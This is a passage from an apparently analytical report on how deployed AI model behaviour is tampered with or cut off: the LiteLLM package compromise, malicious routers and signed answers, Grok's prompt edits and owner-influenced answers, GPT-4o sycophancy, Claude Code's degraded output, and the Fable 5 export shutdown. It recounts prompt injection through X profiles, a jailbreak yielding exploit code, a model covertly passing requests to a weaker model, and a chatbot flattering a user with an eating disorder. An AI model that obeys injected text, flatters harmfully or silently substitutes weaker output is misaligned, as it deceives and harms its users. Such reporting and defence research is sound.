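LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the code added to the altered versions searched the computer for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials, encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. None of the accounts from LiteLLM, PyPI or the engineer who found the attack reports altered model answers, though code running inside a router could have altered them.

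In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer trace the attack to Trivy, a vulnerability scanner (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). LiteLLM's release system fetched Trivy without specifying a fixed version. Attackers had already compromised the scanner, and it ran in an environment that also held LiteLLM's long-lived publishing credentials. With those credentials, the attackers could upload new versions of LiteLLM straight to PyPI without changing its public source code. Help Net Security instead blames dependency confusion, a trick that makes an installer fetch an attacker's package in place of the intended one. PyPI supports the maintainers' version, which is more likely to be right.

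FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* is a first-hand account by the engineer who reported the attack. At 10:58 UTC, the engineer's code editor started a tool that depended on LiteLLM, and so downloaded one of the altered versions six minutes after its upload. A mistake in the attackers' code made it keep starting new copies of itself until 11,000 processes were running and the laptop froze. The engineer forced the laptop to shut down at 11:09 and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to investigate.

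Claude Code first concluded that there was no malware and that its own runaway processes were to blame. The engineer kept asking, and at 11:40 Claude Code found the malicious file inside LiteLLM. At 11:58 it downloaded a fresh copy in an isolated environment and confirmed that PyPI was still distributing the altered version. The engineer emailed PyPI and LiteLLM's maintainers and published a warning at 12:02.

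LiteLLM says the exposure lasted about 40 minutes from 10:39, when the first altered version appeared. It would then have ended at 11:19, which cannot be right if the file was still available at 11:58. PyPI says it received the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, also at 11:58, and blocked the package after 2 hours 32 minutes. By then people and automated systems had downloaded the altered versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations take whatever version is newest. LiteLLM says its official packaged copy was unaffected because it specifies exact versions of its components.

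Luck played a large part in the quick discovery, since better-written malware would not have frozen the laptop. LiteLLM has since begun to separate its security scans from publishing and to replace long-lived credentials with short-lived ones. PyPI advises programmers to wait before installing a new release, for example for three days. That delay would have protected them from this attack, which lasted two and a half hours, but waiting depends on somebody else scanning or installing the release sooner.

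Companies that run their own router must also keep repairing it. A flaw that LiteLLM fixed in August 2026 let any logged-in user make the router send the company's provider keys to an address the user chose, according to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*. Attackers still look for such servers. *InferD* (2026), a study that used imitation AI servers as bait, recorded attempts to steal credentials from one that posed as LiteLLM.

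### Defences on the customer's side

Liu and colleagues built a malicious router and used it to study three defences that customers can set up on their own. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* reports that the results come from artificial data rather than live services.

| Defence | Effect on altered commands | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only downloads from approved sites and installation of approved packages | Blocked all 1,000 attack samples | Blocked 1% of harmless commands |
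| Flag commands that look unusual | Flagged 89% of plain alterations, 50% of swapped packages and 51% of alterations with a hidden trigger | Flagged 6.7% of harmless commands |
| Keep a permanent log of requests and answers | Stopped none | About 1.26 kilobytes per entry |

The approved list is the best of the three, but its perfect score is misleading. In a further test, attackers who knew about the list got past it every time, for instance by putting their code on an approved site. It would still stop a careless attacker, but someone has to keep it up to date.

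Flagging unusual commands causes more trouble because it also flags harmless ones. An agent that runs 300 harmless commands a day would trigger about 20 false alarms, and a developer who sees that many will probably start approving them without looking. When tuned to flag only 1% of harmless commands, the detector caught 43.5% of plain alterations and almost no swapped packages. The log doesn't prevent attacks, but after an incident a firm can use it to work out which sessions passed through the bad router and which passwords to change.

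None of this stops a router from copying what it reads. A customer can reduce the damage by keeping passwords out of the agent's files and by using keys with as few permissions as possible.

### Answers signed by the provider

Checks on the customer's side can't compare a command with the original, so Liu and colleagues propose that the provider, which has the original, sign each answer. A digital signature is a number calculated from a message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, but only the holder of the private key can produce a valid signature for a different message. In the folder example, if the provider signs the command containing "letters" and the router delivers "lettuce", the signature no longer matches and the agent refuses to run the command.

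The signature would cover the model's name, the tool, the details of the command, the reason the model stopped writing and a nonce, which is a random number that the customer sends with each request so that a router can't reuse an old signed answer. Email has a similar system, DKIM, in which the sender's domain signs a message so that the recipient can detect changes made on the way. The signature would help equally whether the router's owner is dishonest or, as with LiteLLM, somebody has taken over an honest owner's router.

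A router might remove the signature and make it look as if the provider never signs. A draft on the website of the IETF, the internet's main standards body, addresses this with a public register of providers' keys, which also records whether each provider signs every answer. If a provider is listed as doing so, a missing signature is a warning. The draft is an individual submission, not a standard.

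As of April 2026, Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that signed its tool calls. Providers would have to do the work of signing, but the main benefit would go to customers who use other companies' routers. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems*, an ICML paper, argues that detection alone cannot solve the problem and that a workable defence must give users, routers and providers a reason to adopt it.

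A provider's signature lets the customer detect changes to the answer, but not changes the router makes to the request. If the router changes the request so that it asks for a folder called "lettuce", the provider will sign the answer to the wrong request. To prevent this, the provider would also have to sign a fingerprint of the request it received, which the customer's software could compare with the fingerprint of the request it sent. Signatures also don't hide passwords from the router. A host's signature on an open-weight model's answer proves that the text came from the host, but not that the host ran the advertised weights.

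Xie and colleagues propose a router that its own operator cannot read. A sealed area of the processor handles the text, and the customer's software checks the chip's attestation before sending anything. The design protects passwords as well as answers, works without the provider's help and added about 6 milliseconds per request in their tests. It still depends on an honest provider and a secure chip. A dishonest operator has no reason to install it, so it protects customers only if they refuse to use routers without it.

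## Incidents in which staff or owners changed a running chatbot

The firm that runs a chatbot can change its answers more easily than a dishonest router can, since the router has to alter text that passes between two other companies. The firm's own staff write the system prompt and can replace it for every user at once. The best-documented cases involve Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok replies publicly when users tag it on X, the social network that xAI owns, so anyone can see and copy a strange answer.

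### Edits that xAI blamed on employees

In February 2025, days after xAI released Grok 3, several X users noticed a new line in its system prompt, which xAI had left open to view: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed that Grok had temporarily refused to use such sources (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He said that an employee formerly at OpenAI made the change without asking anyone, that xAI reversed it as soon as people pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved.

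Users confirmed the wording themselves, but we have only Babuschkin's word for who made the edit and why. If he was right, one employee could change Grok's instructions for every user without anyone else's approval. Babuschkin also said the system was working as it should, since the open prompt had exposed the edit. That is only partly convincing, because users caught the edit after it had gone live and nobody inside the company had stopped it.

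On 14 May 2025 Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, including one about how often HBO had renamed its streaming service and another about a baseball player's salary. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that CNBC reproduced the behaviour. The behaviour stopped within hours, and many of the replies were deleted. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* adds that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

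xAI eventually posted a statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, saying that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, and that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made it had circumvented the company's review process. xAI did not name the person, publish the inserted words or explain how the review had failed.

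Outsiders, including the AI researcher Matthew Guzdial, had already pointed to the system prompt. Grok itself blamed a "rogue employee" and gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the inserted text. Chatbots can invent such answers, so neither is evidence.

Musk often shares claims about violence against white South Africans, and many people suspected him of being behind the edit. The shared subject gives that suspicion some support, but no public evidence ties him to the edit. An owner can also usually get a prompt changed without evading review, though one who expected criticism might prefer an edit that looked like somebody else's.

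xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It also promised further checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

The next change had the owner's backing. In June Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it answered that right-wing violence in the United States tends to be deadlier than left-wing violence, and he promised a fix. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI updated Grok's public prompt over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. By 8 July users were complaining that Grok had turned to the right, and Fortune (2025) reported that it had told one of them that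 electing more Democrats would be "detrimental".

That same day Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI paused its public replies in the evening. Musk first said Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. xAI later blamed an update to "upstream" code, which handles a request before it reaches the model, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The update restored discarded instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and they stayed live for 16 hours. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports xAI's explanation that Grok then drew on existing X posts even when they were extremist. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) records that xAI stressed the fault was independent of the underlying language model.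 xAI removed the code and published a new prompt.

xAI's apology quoted an instruction telling Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison (2026), a computer scientist who blogs about language models, could not find those words in the prompt history on GitHub. Two days earlier, he had guessed from the published prompts that the lines about biased media and political incorrectness were to blame. By xAI's account, the published prompts did not include the instructions responsible.

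The dates also cast doubt on the code update as a full explanation. MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* quotes a thread from the weekend before the update, in which Grok affirmed that a particular group was injecting subversive themes into Hollywood films, and named Jewish executives. In an earlier answer, Grok had criticised such claims as antisemitic myths. If the thread does date from that weekend, an update late on Monday cannot explain it, and the published prompt or some other change must have contributed. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, doubted that any prompt alone could explain the behaviour, since a small prompt edit does not push other companies' models into Nazism. He may well be right that xAI's model was unusually easy to push. xAI did not say who wrote or approved the code update.

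### Grok 4 and its owner's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the antisemitic posts. Users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, bought a subscription and reproduced this at the first attempt. He asked which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. The log of its reasoning, which Grok displays to users, showed a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject, and Grok then answered "Israel". Another user's log showed a search for Grok's own earlier statements, and that time the answer was "Palestine".

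The wording of the question made a large difference. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok ran five general searches and produced a long answer with a table of arguments from both sides. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that Grok searched for Musk's views on abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but did not search for his views when a user asked about the best type of mango.

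Willison got Grok to repeat its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. He guessed that Grok could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, and so used Musk's posts as a guide to what its own opinion should be. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

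The behavior therefore lasted about six days in public, and possibly nobody intended it. Its effect resembles that of a secret loyalty, and *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites a deployed model that consulted one person's views. But Grok 4's behavior was easy to discover, since any subscriber could open the log and read the search. If xAI had hidden the log, users would have seen only the word "Israel".

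### Replaying the old prompts

The New York Times tested how much each of that summer's many prompt changes altered Grok's answers, and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes the method. Reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They put them to Grok through its API, which lets programmers use a model in their own software, each time with a system prompt that xAI had used on an earlier date.

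By the 11 July version of Grok, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. According to FlowingData (2025), about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. A version that xAI sells to businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, which is good evidence that the prompt caused most of the slant.

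According to WUSF (2025), Musk disliked Grok's answer about the greatest threat to Western civilisation and wrote on X that he would "fix that by morning". The answer then changed to one that matched his well-known view.

| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has the American left or right been more violent since 2016? | Impossible to say "without neutral statistics" (16 May) | The left, in number of incidents (6 July) |
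| How many genders are there? | "Potentially infinite" (8 July) | Two (11 July) |
| What is the greatest threat to Western civilisation? | Misinformation and disinformation | Low fertility rates, after Musk's complaint |

Replaying prompts is a good test because only the prompt changes each time. But the API does not reproduce everything that surrounds Grok on X, where other users' posts can affect an answer. The reporters could also replay only the prompts they had, so if they relied on xAI's published versions, their series would omit the instructions that xAI blamed for the Hitler posts.

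A third of the answers moved to the left, which suggests that xAI had only loose control over the result. The result would also have been hard to predict from the prompts. The 11 July version told Grok to be more independent and not to trust the mainstream media blindly. Those instructions don't address how many genders there are. On 15 July xAI went back to an earlier prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers.

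The "fix by morning" was an owner's change, so it would be odd to call it unauthorised. The review xAI promised in May was a rule for employees. Like the two-person rule at the housing app, it would not bind an owner.

### What became of the three promises

xAI did keep publishing prompts. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that its GitHub collection covered Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X and the text that xAI inserts before requests made through the API. Google DeepMind and Meta published no system prompts for their leading models. The collection had gaps, though. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that Grok's website accidentally revealed the instructions for a set of characters, among them a "therapist" and a conspiracy theorist whose prompt told it to convince users that a secret global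 cabal controls the world. The institute's list does not include those characters.

The promise of review is harder for outsiders to judge. The July failure came through a code update, which a rule about prompt edits may not have covered even though the update changed the instructions the model received. In its account, xAI does not say whether anyone reviewed the update.

The monitoring team was first seriously tested in July, when the faulty instructions ran for 16 hours. A worse incident followed in late December, when users flooded Grok's account with requests to undress women and children in real photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimate in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. No employee had secretly edited Grok in this case, and the monitors may have raised the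 alarm without having the authority to switch the feature off. Whether or not they did, the promise of a faster response did not prevent harm on a very large scale.

In August 2026 some users wrote slanders and threats against Musk into their X profiles, then asked Grok to repeat the profiles word for word, which it did publicly. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* reports that the posts quickly disappeared, which is the best sign that somebody was watching. xAI issued no formal statement, and the only explanation, a "prompt-injection glitch", came from Grok. Musk had earlier similarly blamed "adversarial prompting" for a period when Grok ranked him above Isaac Newton and Jesus, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants 'ELON MUSK WATCHES CHILD PORN'*. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether users manipulated a chatbot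 or staff changed it, and a company has an obvious reason to prefer the explanation that blames users.

xAI has continued to publish things after a scandal. In July 2026 users discovered that Grok Build, its coding agent, could upload the whole folder in which they ran it. One reported losing passwords and private photographs this way. xAI switched the uploads off, promised to delete the data and released all of the program's code, including its main system prompt. Willison, who read through the code, found that xAI had published it as a single batch with no history, so nobody could trace how the program had developed.

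### Why a published prompt does not prove which prompt is running

The prompt xAI publishes on GitHub is a copy of the one running on its servers. When Willison looked in July 2025, staff were updating the copy by hand. He urged xAI to publish each new prompt automatically when it went live. That would prevent missed updates, but xAI could still deceive the public because it would control the prompt, the copy and the program that does the copying.

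Even an accurate copy of the prompt may be only part of what the model receives. Other code can add instructions, as it did in July, and each request also includes text from users' posts and profiles. Different versions of the product can also have different prompts. When Willison looked at Grok 4, its prompt still had the line allowing politically incorrect claims, which xAI had already removed from Grok 3's prompt.

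Readers also cannot tell from the prompt which model receives it, and the same instructions can produce quite different answers from a different model. In October 2026, Musk announced that a product called Grok Bot would use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and other companies' image and music models, depending on which was likely to give the best result (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*).

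Asking a chatbot for its prompt is a useful but unreliable check. In July 2025 a subscriber to Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, found that it would not show its instructions. Willison at first thought this was deliberate secrecy. He then learned that the website might simply be failing to display the text, and that the text that did appear might have been the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, found by a web search. He concluded that he could not tell whether the prompt was being deliberately withheld.

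Publishing prompts is still useful, because even a false record gives outsiders something to contradict. Willison could catch xAI's omission only because he could compare the apology with a public history. But proof that a particular prompt is running would have to come from the machine itself, for instance through attestation.

### An approved update at OpenAI

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The update made ChatGPT worse, though nobody had broken a rule. Users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which somebody pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

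OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause in unusual detail. During training, a program scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more of the ones that score well. The update added scores based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, who sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI thinks that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery. This is an early assessment by the company at fault, and outsiders cannot repeat the training to check it.

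The update went through the whole review process. It scored well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it first liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly "off", but no test measured flattery, and managers gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions. The published Model Spec already discouraged flattery, but nobody had checked the update against it.

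OpenAI saw the problem by Sunday and edited the system prompt that night to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The flattering model was in use for roughly five days, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The emergency edit relied on the same power that caused trouble at xAI, but a slow approval process would have kept the flattering version in use longer.

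OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle, so it had not announced it. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch and to test for flattery. Those remedies fit the fault better than requiring another person's approval would have, because the people who approved the update relied on the wrong measurements.

### Slower and quieter changes at Anthropic

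In March and April 2026, programmers who used Claude Code complained that it was getting worse. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had confirmed lowering the default amount of reasoning to "medium" in early March. Some customers could not change that setting. Anthropic later traced the decline to three of its own changes. The first was the lower default. The second was a cost-saving measure with a bug that kept deleting the model's record of its earlier reasoning. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. The third was an instruction to keep answers short, which Anthropic added to the system prompt on 16 April.

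The instruction set limits of 25 words between tool calls and 100 words for a final answer. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic had tested it for weeks and found no harm. During the later investigation, Anthropic ran broader tests that removed parts of the prompt to see what each contributed, and found a 3% drop in quality. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic explains that the three changes affected different users at different times, so the result looked like a general, inconsistent decline. At first it could not distinguish these complaints from the usual ones, and its internal tests did not reproduce the faults.

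Two months later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard, which it intended to keep quiet, against using the model to develop rival frontier models. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that researchers found Fable 5 passing certain requests to a weaker model without notifying the user. Some accused the company of "secret sabotage", according to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic apologised and said that it would make the safeguard visible rather than remove it.

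This was part of the release, not a change to a running service, but it affected customers much as the resellers' model substitution did. Unlike the resellers, Anthropic had a safety argument, which was that a user who learns her request has gone to another model can look for a way around the restriction. But a researcher who doesn't know about the switch may publish the weaker model's results as Fable 5's.

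Google has drawn milder complaints. Platformer describes a 2025 update to Gemini 2.5 Pro that improved the model's programming but, according to some early testers, made it worse at other tasks. It also mentions AI companies' wider habit of withdrawing old models without notice.

### Which changes come to light

Users discovered most of these changes because the answers were absurd or their work suffered. The May 2025 edit inserted South African politics into answers to questions about baseball. A more careful person would have confined it to questions about South Africa, where the slant would have been harder to notice. Platformer predicted at the time that such interventions would become more subtle, relevant and personalised. If that has happened, news reports are unlikely to show it. In the experiment with slanted assistants, people detected the bias about as often as they would have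 by guessing.

The fault behind Claude Code's decline in quality took weeks to identify, even though it was accidental and nobody concealed it. The tool's users were programmers, who find out fairly quickly when code fails to run. A tenant who gets slightly discouraging advice about the tribunal has no comparable way to tell that something is wrong.

The record is probably also unfair to xAI. Grok answers in public, its prompts are partly open, and its owner complains about it on X. If a Google employee had made an edit like the February one to Gemini, users could not have read it in a published prompt. The number of known incidents at a company therefore depends on both how it behaves and how much of its work outsiders can see.

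Researchers have begun to look for changes that nobody has complained about. *Don't Change My View* (2025) adapts a statistical method, originally meant to catch firms using someone else's secret system prompt, to monitor whether a model is being steered towards an ideology. The method needs no extra training and works with any model. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) collected answers from 12 models to more than 12,000 questions almost every day for about four months. Keeping the questions fixed made the days comparable, but it meant the researchers could not follow up odd replies. A survey like this can show that a model's answers shifted on a particular date, but a slant that was present from the first day will look like the model's normal behaviour.

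## Incidents in which suppliers or governments cut off a model

Users notice immediately when a model stops answering, though they may take weeks to notice that its answers have got worse. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models for all customers worldwide because the US government had ordered it to keep foreigners from using them.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

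Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days earlier, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the two share one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday and took effect immediately. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The law firm Steptoe cites reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

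The government used export-control law, which requires a company to have a licence to supply a controlled product to a foreigner abroad. Steptoe explains that the law also treats giving a foreign national access inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. To keep the models running, Anthropic would have needed licences for all its foreign users or a reliable way to exclude them. It could not check nationality in real time, so it excluded all users.

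CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the directive did not itself require a general shutdown. American customers lost access only because Anthropic could not tell which customers were American. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the directive the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. It affected the general public, unlike the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, which concerned military contracts.

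### How the shutdown reached other companies' customers

Many customers buy Claude from a cloud company. AWS (2026) had offered Fable 5 in two ways, one of them through Bedrock. Anthropic cannot access Bedrock's accounts, so it had to ask AWS to cut off the model there. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), an outage listing that rated the incident "minor", reproduces the notice in which AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". AWS had little reason to refuse, because a host also needs a licence to supply a controlled model to foreigners.

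GitHub (2026), which Microsoft owns, suspended Fable 5 in its coding assistant, Copilot, the same day. Copilot kept Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8. The State of AI, a little-known website, reports that sessions already running on Fable 5 failed with errors and that new requests went to a weaker model. It adds that no business contract offered a way around the order, because a national-security control overrides a supplier's promises to its customers.

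Users could do little except switch models, and how easily they could switch depended on their earlier decisions. If the housing app's code had named only Fable 5, tenants would have seen an error message until somebody edited the code. If the app's maker had given a router a ranked list of models, the router would have used the next one on the list. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to search their systems for less obvious links to the suspended models, such as aliases, routing rules and tools that automatically adopt the newest model, which might have moved a company to Fable 5 without anyone there choosing it.

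The firm also told companies not to assume that a substitute was acceptable. A replacement model might need fresh testing, or break a promise to a customer about where data goes. The firm suggested recording when access stopped and which model took over. The housing app's maker could use that record to identify tenants who got advice from a model that nobody had tested on tenancy law.

A company that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would have avoided this kind of interruption, but a government worried about a dangerous model would see being unable to cut it off as a defect.

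Some customers had already restricted their use of Fable 5 for another reason. todai (2026), a news digest, reports that Microsoft stopped its own employees from using the model, at least for a while, because Anthropic required that customers' data be kept for 30 days. Anthropic says it needs the data to investigate attempts to defeat the safeguards, which were meant to make the model safe enough to sell.

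### The dispute over the government's reasons

Anthropic says the government's letter cited national security without giving specifics, and that officials offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

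Axios reported, according to Steptoe's summary, that Amazon warned the White House and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to senior officials. Amazon hosts Claude, has invested heavily in Anthropic and makes competing models. Its warning set off a worldwide shutdown without Amazon having to touch the weights or break its contract. Nothing published suggests that Amazon asked for a shutdown or acted in bad faith, and its own customers lost access to a product. A host that finds a serious flaw ought to report it, but a competitor with worse motives could use the same channel, especially if officials act before the developer has answered.

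The best argument for the order rests on Anthropic's own claim that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Since Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards, a government that hears of a flaw in those safeguards may not want to wait to learn how serious it is. Some Democrats shared the Republican administration's worry, including Senator Mark Kelly, who called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning".

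Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor. In its tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It also said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of harmful tasks. Anthropic argued that because no developer can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, applying the government's standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases.

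These tests are good evidence that the examples in Amazon's report were not especially dangerous. They are weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could have done with the same technique, and Anthropic ran them itself. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards used before and after the order and found both sets extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic describes their view accurately, the technical case for recalling the model was weak.

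Outside experts mostly objected to the breadth of the order. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the deemed-export restriction "just absurd". Security leaders led by Alex Stamos wrote in an open letter that the government had taken the best models away from people who defend computer systems. The objection has some merit, because an American order could not stop attackers from using a Chinese model that had found the same vulnerabilities.

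Anthropic does not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model. It wants a law to set out the process, and the decision to be transparent and based on technical facts. The June order came quickly but gave the company little to respond to, and lifting it took 18 days.

### What came back

The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Anthropic restored public access on 1 July. Some websites wrongly reported a return on 18 June. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed that the model was working there on 1 July, and TraeAI (2026) reproduces a message from GitHub announcing its return to Copilot the same day.

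Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and had already made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

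The new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. Programmers who relied on Fable 5 in its first three days therefore got back a somewhat more restrictive product, even if they had never asked it about security.

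Anthropic built the classifier while "working closely with the government", which at the time could decide whether the company was allowed to sell its best product. No official edited the model, and the government had no technical right to modify it, but its power to stop distribution gave it influence over how the product behaves. This change was authorised and announced. The same pressure could produce a change that neither party announces, and users would have trouble telling it from an ordinary update.

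Anthropic has since offered the government more involvement before release. It promised designated officials earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, and prompt warning of serious jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners it is also drafting a common way to score jailbreaks on four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
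- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort an attack with it requires
- how easily other people could find the technique

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on at least the first of these. An agreed scale might stop a government from treating every jailbreak as an emergency, but the companies drafting this scale sell the models it would be used to assess.

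### Suppliers that cut off a competitor's product

A developer can withdraw its model from an intermediary for commercial reasons, without a government order. Makers of code editors are particularly exposed, because programmers choose an editor partly for the models it offers, and the developers of those models sell their own coding tools.

In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude 3 models. Windsurf is a code editor that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy at the time. Its chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had given less than five days' notice and that Windsurf had wanted to keep paying for full capacity. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and preferred to reserve it for lasting partners.

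Windsurf's users could connect their own Anthropic accounts or switch to another model, such as Google's Gemini. OpenAI's purchase then fell through, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access to Claude after Cognition bought the company in July. This suggests that OpenAI's expected ownership mattered more than the shortage of computing power, though the shortage may also have been real.

OpenAI gave Cursor, another code editor, much longer notice. SpaceX, which by then owned xAI and X, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would end its contract with Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the final day. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited period after a change of owner. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, 76 days, but said it would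 not supply Cursor with any new models in the meantime.

OpenAI said it would pull its models from Cursor because it could not trust Elon Musk's companies to keep to its terms. It said that Twitter had broken a contract after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) explains that the admission concerned distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of another company's model. An intermediary such as Cursor is well placed to do this. OpenAI and Musk had also just fought a lawsuit and were competing for the same customers, so OpenAI may have had other reasons.

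The planned cutoff would have inconvenienced Cursor's users but left the editor largely usable. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), users could switch to another company's model, install Codex as an extension inside the editor, or enter their own OpenAI key. The key would not work with autocomplete, background agents and several other features, and anyone using one would pay OpenAI separately. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell put OpenAI's share of the editor's model traffic at about 5%, and Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor.

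OpenAI never carried out its planned cutoff of Cursor, which would have left the editor's users without new OpenAI models. On 12 November it extended access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the editor Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model.

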